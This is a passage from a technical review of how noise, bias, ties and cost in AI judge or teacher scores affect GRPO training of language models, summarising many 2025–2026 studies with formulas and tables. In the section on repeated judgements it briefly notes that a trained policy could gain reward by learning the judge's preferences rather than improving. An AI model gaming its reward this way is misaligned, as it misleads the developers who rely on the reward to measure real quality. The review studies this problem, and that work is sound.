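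Zheng and colleagues also made 55 versions of each plan that kept every fact but changed the wording, layout or order. Gemini's scores now varied too, with a variance of up to 1.72. Changing the order in which one plan discussed its three travellers moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek's scores for five such orderings ranged from 3.5 to 8.3. Among the better plans for groups of eight, rewriting the plan caused about 2.6 times as much variance as repeating the call.

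A developer who only repeated the call would have concluded that Gemini was a noise-free teacher. The rollout's wording stays the same across repeated calls, so a bias toward that wording affects every call equally, and averaging the calls doesn't remove it. A policy can also learn this bias, unlike noise that varies randomly between calls.

The choice of teacher has a similarly lasting effect. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared repeated scores from one judge with scores from three. When GPT-4o mini scored the same output ten times, the standard deviation was between 0.043 and 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on which quality it was judging. Across GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3, it was between 0.100 and 0.221, two to four times as large.

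Part of this gap came from differences in strictness. When the judges assessed faithfulness to a source text, GPT-4o mini gave 90% of the outputs the lowest score because it required explicit support where Llama accepted a reasonable inference. GRPO would cancel a constant difference in strictness. But the judges also ranked the outputs differently, with average rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.68, and GRPO can't cancel that. Since a training run normally uses one teacher, that teacher's particular standards bias every update in the same direction.

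Sampling noise can also become permanent. In the stored-votes method, the teacher answers each question eight times before training. If a wrong answer wins that vote by chance, the method scores every rollout on that question against the same wrong pseudo-label for the whole run. Scoring a rollout again would give the same reward, so it would not reveal the error.

### Randomness from the policy

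Training is random even with a perfect answer checker, because the policy samples its rollouts. Suppose it solves a question half the time and GRPO uses groups of four. A right answer's advantage then depends on the other three rollouts in its group:

| Other right answers in the group | Probability | Advantage of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | +1.73 |
| 1 | 3/8 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 3/8 | +0.58 |
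| 3 | 1/8 | 0 |

The same correct solution can be reinforced strongly or not at all, depending on chance. The problem is worse on hard questions. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no right answer, so the policy learns nothing from them. With groups of 64, only about one group in 850 contains no right answer.

The group mean is also only an estimate of the policy's average reward. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the rewards divided by the square root of the group size, so it is 35% of a standard deviation for eight rollouts and 12.5% for 64. More teacher calls make each score more precise but don't increase the group size.

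### Separating true spread from teacher noise

The scores in a group differ because the teacher consistently rates some rollouts higher than others and because each score contains noise. A developer can separate the two effects by scoring the same rollouts repeatedly. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Thomson* to choose judges for a family of models that Thomson Reuters trained for legal and tax work.

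Write the score that rollout $i$ gets on call $j$ as

$$r_{ij} = m_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $m_i$ is the average score that the teacher would give the rollout over a very large number of calls, and $e_{ij}$ is the noise in one call. Let $S$ be the variance of $m_i$ between rollouts to the same question, and $N$ the variance of the noise. If the noise is independent of $m_i$, the variances add up, so the spread that training sees with one call per rollout is

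$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = S + N$$

To estimate $N$, score each rollout $J$ times, compute the variance of its $J$ scores, and average this over all the rollouts. It might seem that the variance of the rollouts' average scores $\bar r_i$ would then give $S$, but each average still contains noise with a variance of $N/J$, which has to come off:

$$\hat S = \mathrm{Var}_i(\bar r_i) - \frac{\hat N}{J}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat S}{\hat N}}$$

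Chen and colleagues calculate the same signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in a different way. They compute the spread that a single call per rollout would produce, divide it by the noise variance, subtract 1 and take the square root.

For example, suppose a teacher scores four rollouts twice each.

| Rollout | First score | Second score | Average | Variance of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
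| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The noise variance is 0.02. The four averages have a variance of 0.033, and subtracting half the noise variance leaves a true variance of 0.023. The ratio of true variance to noise variance is 1.17, and its square root gives an SNR of 1.08. Almost half of the variance in the training reward would therefore be noise. Eight scores are far too few for a reliable estimate, so in practice Chen and colleagues pool the results over a fixed set of questions.

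An SNR of about 1 means the signal and the noise are the same size. If a judge's scores don't depend on which rollout it is reading, the SNR is zero on average, even if the scores vary widely. Chen and colleagues found that the SNR helped predict whether a reward would rise during training. They recalculated it whenever they changed the judge model, its prompt, its reasoning effort or the number of criteria in each call, and rejected versions in which noise dominated.

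Chen and colleagues did not try to make the SNR as high as possible, because their method counts every stable difference as signal, whether or not it reflects quality. For example, a judge that always scores longer answers higher would have an excellent SNR. They therefore relied on legal and other subject experts to check that the scores measured quality.

### How much averaging helps

Averaging $k$ independent calls reduces the noise variance from $N$ to $N/k$ and leaves $S$ unchanged. The covariance between the averaged score and the noise-free score $m_i$ is $S$, because the noise is unrelated to $m_i$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives their correlation:

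$$\rho_k = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S}\,\sqrt{S + N/k}} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S + N/k}}$$

If the noise is as large as the true spread, the correlation is 0.71 with one call, 0.89 with four and 0.94 with eight. The first few calls therefore bring most of the benefit, and every call costs money.

For GRPO, this correlation also measures how much of the true signal remains in the advantages. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the advantages the same overall size whether or not the scores are noisy, so more noise means less signal. With one call and equal signal and noise variance, the part of each advantage that reflects a real difference shrinks to about 71% of its noise-free size, and noise makes up half the advantages' variance.

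Zheng and colleagues ask how often noise reverses an update, so that training discourages a rollout it should encourage. They consider a rollout whose true score is one standard deviation from the group mean, and assume independent noise with a normal distribution. Subtracting the group mean also removes a little of the rollout's own noise, since its score is part of that mean. For a group of $G$ rollouts and one call each, the probability that the advantage has the right sign is

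$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{S/N}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (Zheng and colleagues call $S/N$ itself the signal-to-noise ratio, so their 4 is an SNR of 2 in the *Thomson* report.) Replacing $N$ with $N/k$ extends the formula to several calls. The table combines the two results for groups of eight. Each cell shows the correlation and then the probability of the right sign.

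| Noise variance | 1 call | 4 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the true spread | 0.89, 98% | 0.97, over 99% | 0.98, over 99% |
| Equal to the true spread | 0.71, 86% | 0.89, 98% | 0.94, over 99% |
| Four times the true spread | 0.45, 70% | 0.71, 86% | 0.82, 93% |

The 86% figure is optimistic, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, because many rollouts lie closer to the mean. For a rollout a quarter of a standard deviation away, the probability falls to about 61%. But confusing two rollouts of nearly equal quality during training does the policy little harm. Independent errors also tend to cancel over thousands of updates, so they mainly slow learning.

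Both formulas compare the score with the teacher's long-run average, not with correctness. Suppose that average has a correlation of 0.6 with correctness. A single call's score would then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.42, and the average of eight calls would have 0.57. Adding more calls could not raise the correlation above 0.6, because averaging doesn't remove errors that recur in every call.

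### Does a more stable reward train a better policy?

Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter travel planner using GRPO with four rewards. The first was a single overall score, the second combined scores for fixed aspects of quality, and the third used a checklist. The fourth, their own method, scored the plan separately for each traveller and combined the results using weights set before it was given any plan. They had found that a judge giving an overall score seemed to weight each traveller differently from one version of a plan to the next.

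The table shows how stable each reward is and how the policy trained with it performed. The variance is calculated from Gemini's scores across rewritten plans for groups of eight, excluding low-quality plans. The last column gives the travel group's average satisfaction in a separate test, where the untrained policy scored 6.17.

| Reward | Variance across rewritten plans | Satisfaction after training |
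|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 1.57 | 6.50 |
| Fixed aspects of quality | 0.82 | 6.31 |
| Checklist | 2.22 | 6.28 |
| Separate score for each traveller | 0.75 | 7.07 |

The most stable reward produced the best policy and the least stable produced the worst, which fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation. But stability can't fully explain the results, because scoring fixed aspects of quality was about twice as stable as giving an overall score, yet produced a worse policy. Scoring each traveller's satisfaction probably also helped because it came closer to what the test measured.

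### When the reward hardly varies

A reward can also teach slowly because it has too little spread, even if its ranking is perfect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved this for policy-gradient training with a KL penalty. If all the responses that the policy is likely to write earn nearly the same reward, none is far from the average, so the gradient is tiny. Razin and colleagues show that the gradient can't grow quickly from there either, so the time $t$ needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount has a lower limit:

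$$t \ge c\,V^{-1/3}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the reward under the starting policy, averaged over the training questions. The constant $c$ depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the network. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The limit applies to any measure of quality, including the true quality that the reward is meant to represent.

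A more accurate reward can therefore be worse for training. For a simplified policy that stores a separate probability for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward but fast with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. The inaccurate reward works because it scores one good response much higher than all the others. They also prove that the best reward depends on the policy being trained, because a reward may give clearly different scores to the responses one policy tends to produce but similar scores to those of another.

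They tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model as the "true" reward. They trained five imitations of it, with accuracies of 59% to 66% on pairs of the policy's own responses. They also made a version of the true reward that kept its ranking but squeezed the scores together. This version had 100% accuracy but a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the imitations. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate imitations did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the training reward and at −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses.

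In the first two passes, training on one imitation of the true reward improved the policy faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training on an imitation, though, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues found that the average of accuracy and variance predicted the early gains better than either did alone.

The theorem is less worrying for GRPO than it first appears, because Razin and colleagues mostly used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the differences between scores, but only if the teacher noise shrinks by the same factor. The two teachers described at the start had identical advantages, though one gave scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 and the other gave 0.99, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.93. If each score has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, about what Dalerci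 and colleagues measured for one judge, the correlation between noisy and noise-free scores is 0.98 for the first teacher but only 0.45 for the second.

### Ties

Dividing by the standard deviation can't help when rewards are exactly equal. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the tie rate, which is the share of rollout pairs within a group that have equal rewards, and the share of groups in which all the rewards are equal. If six of eight rollouts score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 54%. The group still provides a training signal because two of its rewards differ from the rest.

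One study trained small policies to answer medical and scientific questions and used a judge to check each response against a list of criteria. When the judge gave a true-or-false verdict on each criterion in a separate call, 26% to 38% of response pairs tied, and in 3% to 8% of groups every response got the same score. Asking about all the criteria in one call usually made ties more common. In the worst case, the share of tied pairs rose from 26% to 64%, and the share of uniform groups from 3% to 34%.

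Replacing the true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. The policies trained on ratings also did better than those trained on verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. That judge's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings when measured against a panel of three larger models. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a policy can learn more from a less accurate reward if that reward separates the rollouts more. But many of the differences between the trained policies were small compared with the variation between runs.

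Ties alone don't predict the result of training very well. In one of the medical experiments, the judge gave only verdicts. The tie rate was 69%, compared with 35% when the judge explained itself first, and 39% of groups were uniform, compared with 6%. The trained policies still scored almost the same on the medical test set, at 0.323 and 0.321, although one would expect the additional ties and uniform groups to make learning much slower.

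A low tie rate can also be misleading because noise breaks ties. A teacher that added a random number to every score would almost never produce two equal rewards, so it would look ideal on Zhang and colleagues' two counts. A developer who moves from verdicts to finer scores should therefore rescore some rollouts to check that the new differences are repeatable.

### Moving less where the score is uncertain

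Averaging treats every rollout alike, but some scores are noisier than others. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use this by making the policy more cautious where the reward is uncertain. They multiply the KL penalty by the variance $\sigma^2$ of the response's score:

$$\hat R(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

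Here $\hat R$ is the estimated reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Suppose a response has an estimated reward of 3 and is now twice as likely as at the start, so the logarithm is 0.69. The penalty reduces the reward to 2.31 if the variance is 1 and to 0.23 if it is 4, so higher variance leaves much less incentive to make the response more likely.

Banerjee and colleagues assume that each score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of known variance. They prove that, with a quadratic limit on how far the policy can move, accounting for the variance never increases the risk of doing worse than the starting policy. In a simulation with three possible responses, ordinary training ended below the starting policy 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware method. The example suits the method unusually well because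 the worst response also has the noisiest score.

They also give a formula for the best policy under the new penalty, in which a response's probability grows with the ratio of its reward to its variance. This can't be quite right. Adding the same constant to every reward should not change which policy is best, but it does change those ratios. Solving the problem directly gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y) - \mu(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right)$$

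where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\mu(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A precise score therefore raises the probability of a response whose reward is above $\mu$ and lowers that of a response below it.

In experiments with three language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the variance-aware version for each combination of policy and teacher. Rewards consistently varied less between the variance-aware runs. For GPT-2, the variance came from ten separately trained reward models. For the other two policies, a prompted teacher gave a range of plausible scores, and the "true" reward was the midpoint of that range. The experiments therefore show that variance-aware training followed the teacher's scores more reliably, but not that it produced better text.

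A developer could apply the idea to a confidence reward by estimating the variance from repeated teacher calls, but this would miss the larger differences that Dalerci and colleagues found between teachers. Scores from several models would be a safer basis for the estimate. If the repeated calls all agree, the estimated variance is zero and the penalty disappears. The policy can then move furthest towards the responses that the teacher accepts every time, including any it accepts by mistake.

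## How many teacher calls are worth their cost?

A judge that grades every rollout needs far more calls than a teacher that answers the questions itself. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 questions, with eight rollouts for each. Grading every rollout eight times takes 64,000 calls on each pass, while answering every question eight times takes 8,000 calls, and the teacher's stored votes can be reused on every later pass.

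| What the teacher does | Calls on the first pass | Calls over five passes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers each question eight times | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Grades each rollout once | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Grades each rollout eight times | 64,000 | 320,000 |

Over five passes, the developer could take 64 answers to each question instead of eight and still make a fifth as many calls as the judge that grades everything eight times. Using a checklist with a separate call for each of eight criteria raises the judge's count further, from 64,000 calls to 512,000.

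A developer can sometimes store a judge's verdicts too, if the policy tends to repeat the same answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), training with a fixed key made from one judge's verdicts on the untrained policy's answers reproduced the effect of training with that judge live. This wouldn't work for long solutions, which are different every time.

### The price of a call

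A call costs much less if the judge gives a one-token verdict than if it reasons in writing first. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists GPT-5.4's prices as $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If the judge reads 600 tokens of instructions, question and solution, a one-token verdict costs about $0.0015. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning first, the call costs $0.009, six times as much.

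Some providers charge for a prompt only once when a developer requests several responses to it. In this example, that reduces the price of eight reasoned verdicts from $0.072 to about $0.062. The saving is only 15% because most of the money pays for the reasoning. If the judge wrote 50 tokens each time, the saving would be 58%.

One-token verdicts on all 8,000 rollouts in one pass would cost about $12, while eight reasoned verdicts on each rollout would cost about $490. Repeating a one-token verdict with the same prompt would help very little, because there is almost no sampling noise to average out.

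### What repeated scores buy

Lail and Markham tested repeated scoring on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. Each example has one good response and three worse ones. The judge writes a short explanation and scores each response from 1 to 10, and it succeeds only if the good response gets the highest score outright. In some runs, they added a sentence to the prompt about what mattered for that type of question, such as valid reasoning and a correct answer in mathematics. The table shows some of their results, with costs relative to a single GPT-5.4 score for each response.

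| Judge | Scores averaged | Added sentence | Accuracy (%) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | No | 79.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8 | 1.3 |

Averaging eight scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. It cost five times as much as a single score, rather than eight, because Lail and Markham counted the prompt only once. Three scores gave about 70% of the improvement and, by the same accounting, would cost a little over twice as much as one. The last five scores therefore account for most of the extra cost but add only about three percentage points of accuracy.

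GPT-5.4 mini was better value than the larger GPT-5.4. With eight scores and the added sentence, mini also reached 81.5%, at about a quarter of the cost of GPT-5.4's eight scores. Averaging eight scores helped smaller judges more, adding 9.8 points for GPT-5.4, 14.4 for mini and 19.1 for nano. Claude Haiku 4.5, another small model, had the best result in the study.

These gains probably overstate how much better the judge became at recognising good responses, because the test counts every tie as a failure. GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of examples with one score and on only 4.5% with eight. If these were all ties for first place, it chose a worse response outright in 7.9% of examples with one score and in 14.0% with eight. Averaging turned many ties into right choices but some into wrong ones. If every tie was between the good response and one other, picking between them at random would have given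 81.9% with one score and 83.8% with eight, a gain of about two points.

Breaking ties is still useful in GRPO, but a developer who can read the judge's token probabilities may not need eight calls to do it. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, takes one call and rarely produces ties.

An older experiment supports this reading. Lee and colleagues recorded their judge's preferences as soft labels, so there were few ties to break. They sampled several rationales for each pair of summaries and averaged the resulting probabilities. With a single rationale at temperature 0, the judge agreed with people 78.0% of the time. With 16 rationales, agreement fell to 76.2% at temperature 0.3 and to 72.8% at 1.0. Averaging four rationales gave nearly the same results as averaging 16.

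Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling at higher temperatures produced worse rationales. If so, averaging removed the variation between them but not the drop in quality. Written reasoning raised agreement only slightly, from 76.1% to 77.5% with their basic prompt. The size of the judge mattered far more. Agreement fell from 78.0% with the largest version of PaLM 2 to 62.7% with the smallest. They could use the largest because it labelled each comparison once, before training. When a judge had to score responses during training, they used the smallest to save computing power.

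That experiment used judges from 2023, and a temperature of zero isn't always better. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *RAR^2* that it made a recent judge more consistent but lowered its agreement with human experts by more than 15%, compared with sampling at high reasoning effort.

Lail and Markham measured judging accuracy but did not train a policy. They also switched off the models' separate reasoning mode. That mode might reduce the noise by itself, leaving less for averaging to remove. Their results help a developer choose a judge, but they don't show how much a policy would gain from eight scores.

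### Extra calls for doubtful cases

Paying for eight scores seems wasteful when a response is easy to judge. A developer could start with a few cheap scores and buy more only if those differ. Lail and Markham tried several versions of this idea, using the spread of GPT-5.4 mini's scores to decide when to call the full-size model.

The spread predicted errors weakly, with an AUC of about 0.60. A low-budget scheme that requested more full-size scores for uncertain responses reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Averaging eight scores from mini reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost.

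Part of the problem is specific to this test. Replacing the scores of one or two of the four responses often leaves the same response ranked first, so the extra calls don't change the result. In GRPO, a more precise score changes the advantages even if the order stays the same, so targeted calls might do better there. But they still wouldn't correct errors that the judge makes on every call.

### Rollouts or teacher calls?

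Money spent on teacher calls could instead buy more rollouts. A simplified calculation shows how to divide a fixed budget between them. Let a rollout cost $c_r$ and a teacher call $c_t$. With $k$ calls per rollout, a budget $B$ buys

$$G = \frac{B}{c_r + k\,c_t}$$

rollouts. As before, $S$ is the variance of the noise-free scores between rollouts, which comes from the policy's sampling, and $N$ is the variance of the teacher's noise in one call. The average score of the $G$ rollouts then has the variance

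$$\frac{S + N/k}{G} = \frac{(S + N/k)(c_r + k\,c_t)}{B}$$

This is a rough stand-in for the noise in the policy update. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only two terms that depend on $k$. One is $S c_t k$, which grows because extra calls leave less money for rollouts. The other is $N c_r / k$, which shrinks because extra calls remove teacher noise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{N}{S}\cdot\frac{c_r}{c_t}}$$

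If the two variances are equal and a rollout uses four times as much of the budget as a teacher call, $k^*$ is 2. The table shows results for $k$ near 2 when both variances are 1 and the total budget is equivalent to 120 teacher calls.

| Teacher calls per rollout | Rollouts | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.113 |

Two calls are only slightly better than one or four, so the exact number hardly matters near the optimum. Eight calls are too many, since the variance is higher than with one. If the teacher's noise had four times the variance, the best number would be four. If the teacher were a large model that reasoned at length, and each call took four times as much compute as a rollout, the formula would give 0.5, which in practice means one call.

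The formula doesn't apply to a teacher that answers the questions itself, because the cost of its calls doesn't grow with the number of rollouts. It also leaves out several things that matter for a judge:

- It treats all questions alike. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead predicts how often the policy will solve each question and divides a fixed number of rollouts unevenly to reduce the noise in the update.
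- It ignores errors that recur on every call, which more rollouts wouldn't remove either.
- It ignores GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses what that division does to rewards that average many votes. Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and grades each of eight rollouts eight times. Seven rollouts get no "yes", and the eighth gets one stray "yes". The eighth rollout's average reward is only 0.125, but its advantage is +2.65, the same as if all eight of its verdicts had been "yes". The paper describes this as a worst case, not the usual outcome.

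### Repeated judgements in training

Yin and colleagues varied the number of judgements per response while training models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on medical and professional questions. A 120-billion-parameter judge checked each response against a list of criteria. Performance improved as the number of judgements rose to five, then levelled off. Going from five to seven required 40% more judge calls, but changed performance by at most 0.54% and made it worse in three of four settings.

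Besides averaging the repeated judgements, their method uses them to separate real differences between responses from judge noise on each criterion. It drops a criterion for a question if the noise left after averaging probably outweighs the real differences. With five judgements per response, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 49.7% on HealthBench, compared with 46.2% when the reward averaged every criterion. Dropping the same share of criteria at random lowered the score to 43.1%.

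The same judge model graded both training and test responses, so the policy could have gained by learning the judge's preferences. But human experts also preferred the new method in blind comparisons, in 72 of 100 medical pairs and 79 of 100 legal and financial ones. The extra judgements were therefore worth having, at least when the developer used them to find unreliable criteria. However, the method is sensitive to its settings. A stricter cutoff, which removed about a quarter of the medical criteria, lowered the score to 44.6%, below plain averaging.

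Each training step used 16 questions with 16 responses each, and the judge assessed every response five times. That made 1,280 judgements per step, or 1.28 million over 1,000 steps. The judge ran on 16 GPUs, while the 4-billion-parameter policy trained on eight. Yin and colleagues report that their method added less than 3% to training time, but they compared it with a method that also averages repeated judgements. Running the calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

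### Choosing a cheaper teacher

A more expensive judge isn't reliably a better one. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 624 citations, many of them deliberately made wrong or misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 23 times as much per decision as GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini was better at deciding whether a source was relevant, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.908 to Opus's 0.866. On whether the source supported the claim, the differences between the eight judges were within the margin of error.

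That study involved no training, but *QUBRIC* (2026) found something similar when it compared judges used in reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter judge produced policies about as good as those from a 235-billion-parameter judge and a leading commercial model.

The money could also go toward using several judges, but judges tend to make the same mistakes. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use agents, found that a majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by only about a point, at several times the cost. *RoPoLL* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. If the correlation between their errors is 0.4, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.5. Votes from a single model also tend to share mistakes, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*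 (2026) concludes that majority voting doesn't generally make a judge more reliable.

The largest saving in a training experiment came from a judge that generates no text. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The researchers gave a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model a question, a response and one criterion, and trained the probe on the resulting activations to predict whether GPT-4o would judge that the response met the criterion. Labelling 500 responses to train the probe cost about $2.43.

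They compared the probe with an 8-billion-parameter judge that generated its verdicts as text. Each supplied the GRPO reward for training the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions for 800 steps, and GPT-4o graded the final policies.

| | 1.7-billion-parameter probe | 8-billion-parameter judge writing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Total judging time | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours |
| Elapsed training time | 8 h 52 min | 11 h 12 min |
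| Policy's score (0.232 before training) | 0.643 | 0.594 |

The probe needed less than a tenth of the judging time that written verdicts did, and it produced a higher-scoring policy. Elapsed time fell by only 21%, because judge calls ran in parallel and generating rollouts and updating the policy's weights still took time. The difference in quality is less certain than the time saved. Each policy came from a single training run, the test had 100 questions, and the confidence intervals overlap (0.573 to 0.708 for the probe and 0.523 to 0.662 for the written verdicts). The two judges also differ in both size and method.

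Reading the small model's "Yes" and "No" probabilities would have worked much less well than the probe. On a fixed set of science responses, the probabilities gave an average F1 score of 0.449 against GPT-4o's labels, compared with 0.835 for the probe. The small model's activations evidently contained information that was missing from its one-word answer. But a developer needs labelled examples to extract that information, and probably new ones when the subject changes much.

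Larger probes agreed with GPT-4o better on the fixed responses but trained worse policies. The 8-billion-parameter probe had an F1 score of 0.864, yet the policy trained with it scored only 0.506. In a sample of eight groups of rollouts from late in training, this probe gave every rollout a reward above 0.95, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the small probe. A developer choosing a judge on a fixed test set would have picked the larger probe, paid more per call and ended up with a worse policy.

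## What does the policy learn when the teacher is confidently wrong?

When the teacher makes the same mistake on every call, it looks certain, so the policy is steadily rewarded for the wrong behaviour. Extra teacher calls don't remove this kind of error. The harm depends on how often such mistakes happen and whether they follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

### How often confident answers are wrong

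*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well a model's agreement with itself predicts correctness on hard questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course sampled 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table shows the GPQA results in percent.

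| Model | Average agreement | Majority answers that were right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong majority answers among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80 | 52 | 59 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason first | 79 | 58 | 59 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 48 | 77 | 48 |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mini version. When at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, that answer was wrong almost half the time. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, even though the participants wrote their own prompts. Resampling or rewording the prompts would not have exposed those errors.

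These models date from 2025, and current teachers would answer many more of the questions correctly, especially if they reasoned first. But some questions will still be hard for a newer teacher, and high agreement on those may be just as misleading.

Other confidence measures have similar problems. On 50 of the GPQA questions, Ding found that correctness correlated at 0.31 with agreement, 0.21 with stated confidence and 0.19 with P(True), but 50 questions are too few to say which is best. Results also vary with question format and language. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cites older studies in which token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but much less so on free-form answers. On a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found a calibration error of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43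 for token probabilities, while in English the two methods had about the same error.

Calibration can also get worse on problems unlike those used in training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested this by taking the majority answer from several samples and averaging the confidence the model stated for it. The calibration error was 17.6 points on problems like those used in training and 30.5 points on other kinds. The paper's fine-tuning method reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points, so the error on unfamiliar problems was still nearly twice as large.

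A judge can look better than it is when its scores are pooled across many prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variance in its scores came from differences between prompts, which don't count in GRPO. Choosing the highest-scoring response to each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

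### When the judge doesn't know the answer

A judge without a reference answer has to know the answer or work it out. If it can't, it may accept any plausible response. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the checkers and judges that supply rewards. In one, Zhou and colleagues tested judges on solutions from models of different strengths. The judges caught 68% of the wrong solutions from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. They also rejected 49% of the right solutions to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. These errors were therefore most common with strong models and hard problems, where a developer would most need a teacher.

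*RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares judges with expert graders on people's mathematics solutions. The judges were too generous when the approach looked plausible or the final answer was right. In two of the paper's case studies, the judge identified the key error but still gave too high a score.

### Why more samples can make things worse

All the samples from one teacher come from the same weights, so a false belief or bad shortcut in those weights will show up in most of the samples, and a vote will confirm it.

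If a teacher gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine samples is right only 27% of the time, and a vote of 51 samples about 7%. Adding samples makes the reward more stable but also more likely to be wrong.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Random errors in the reward do surprisingly little damage. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain why with a simple model of GRPO, in which a judge accepts or rejects each answer. What matters is the difference between two acceptance rates:

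$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.5, so right answers earn 0.5 more than wrong ones on average. With a perfect checker, they would earn 1 more. GRPO divides this gap by the standard deviation of the rewards. When half the rollouts are right, the gap in average advantage is 1.05 with this judge and 2 with the perfect checker, so the policy learns about half as fast with the judge.

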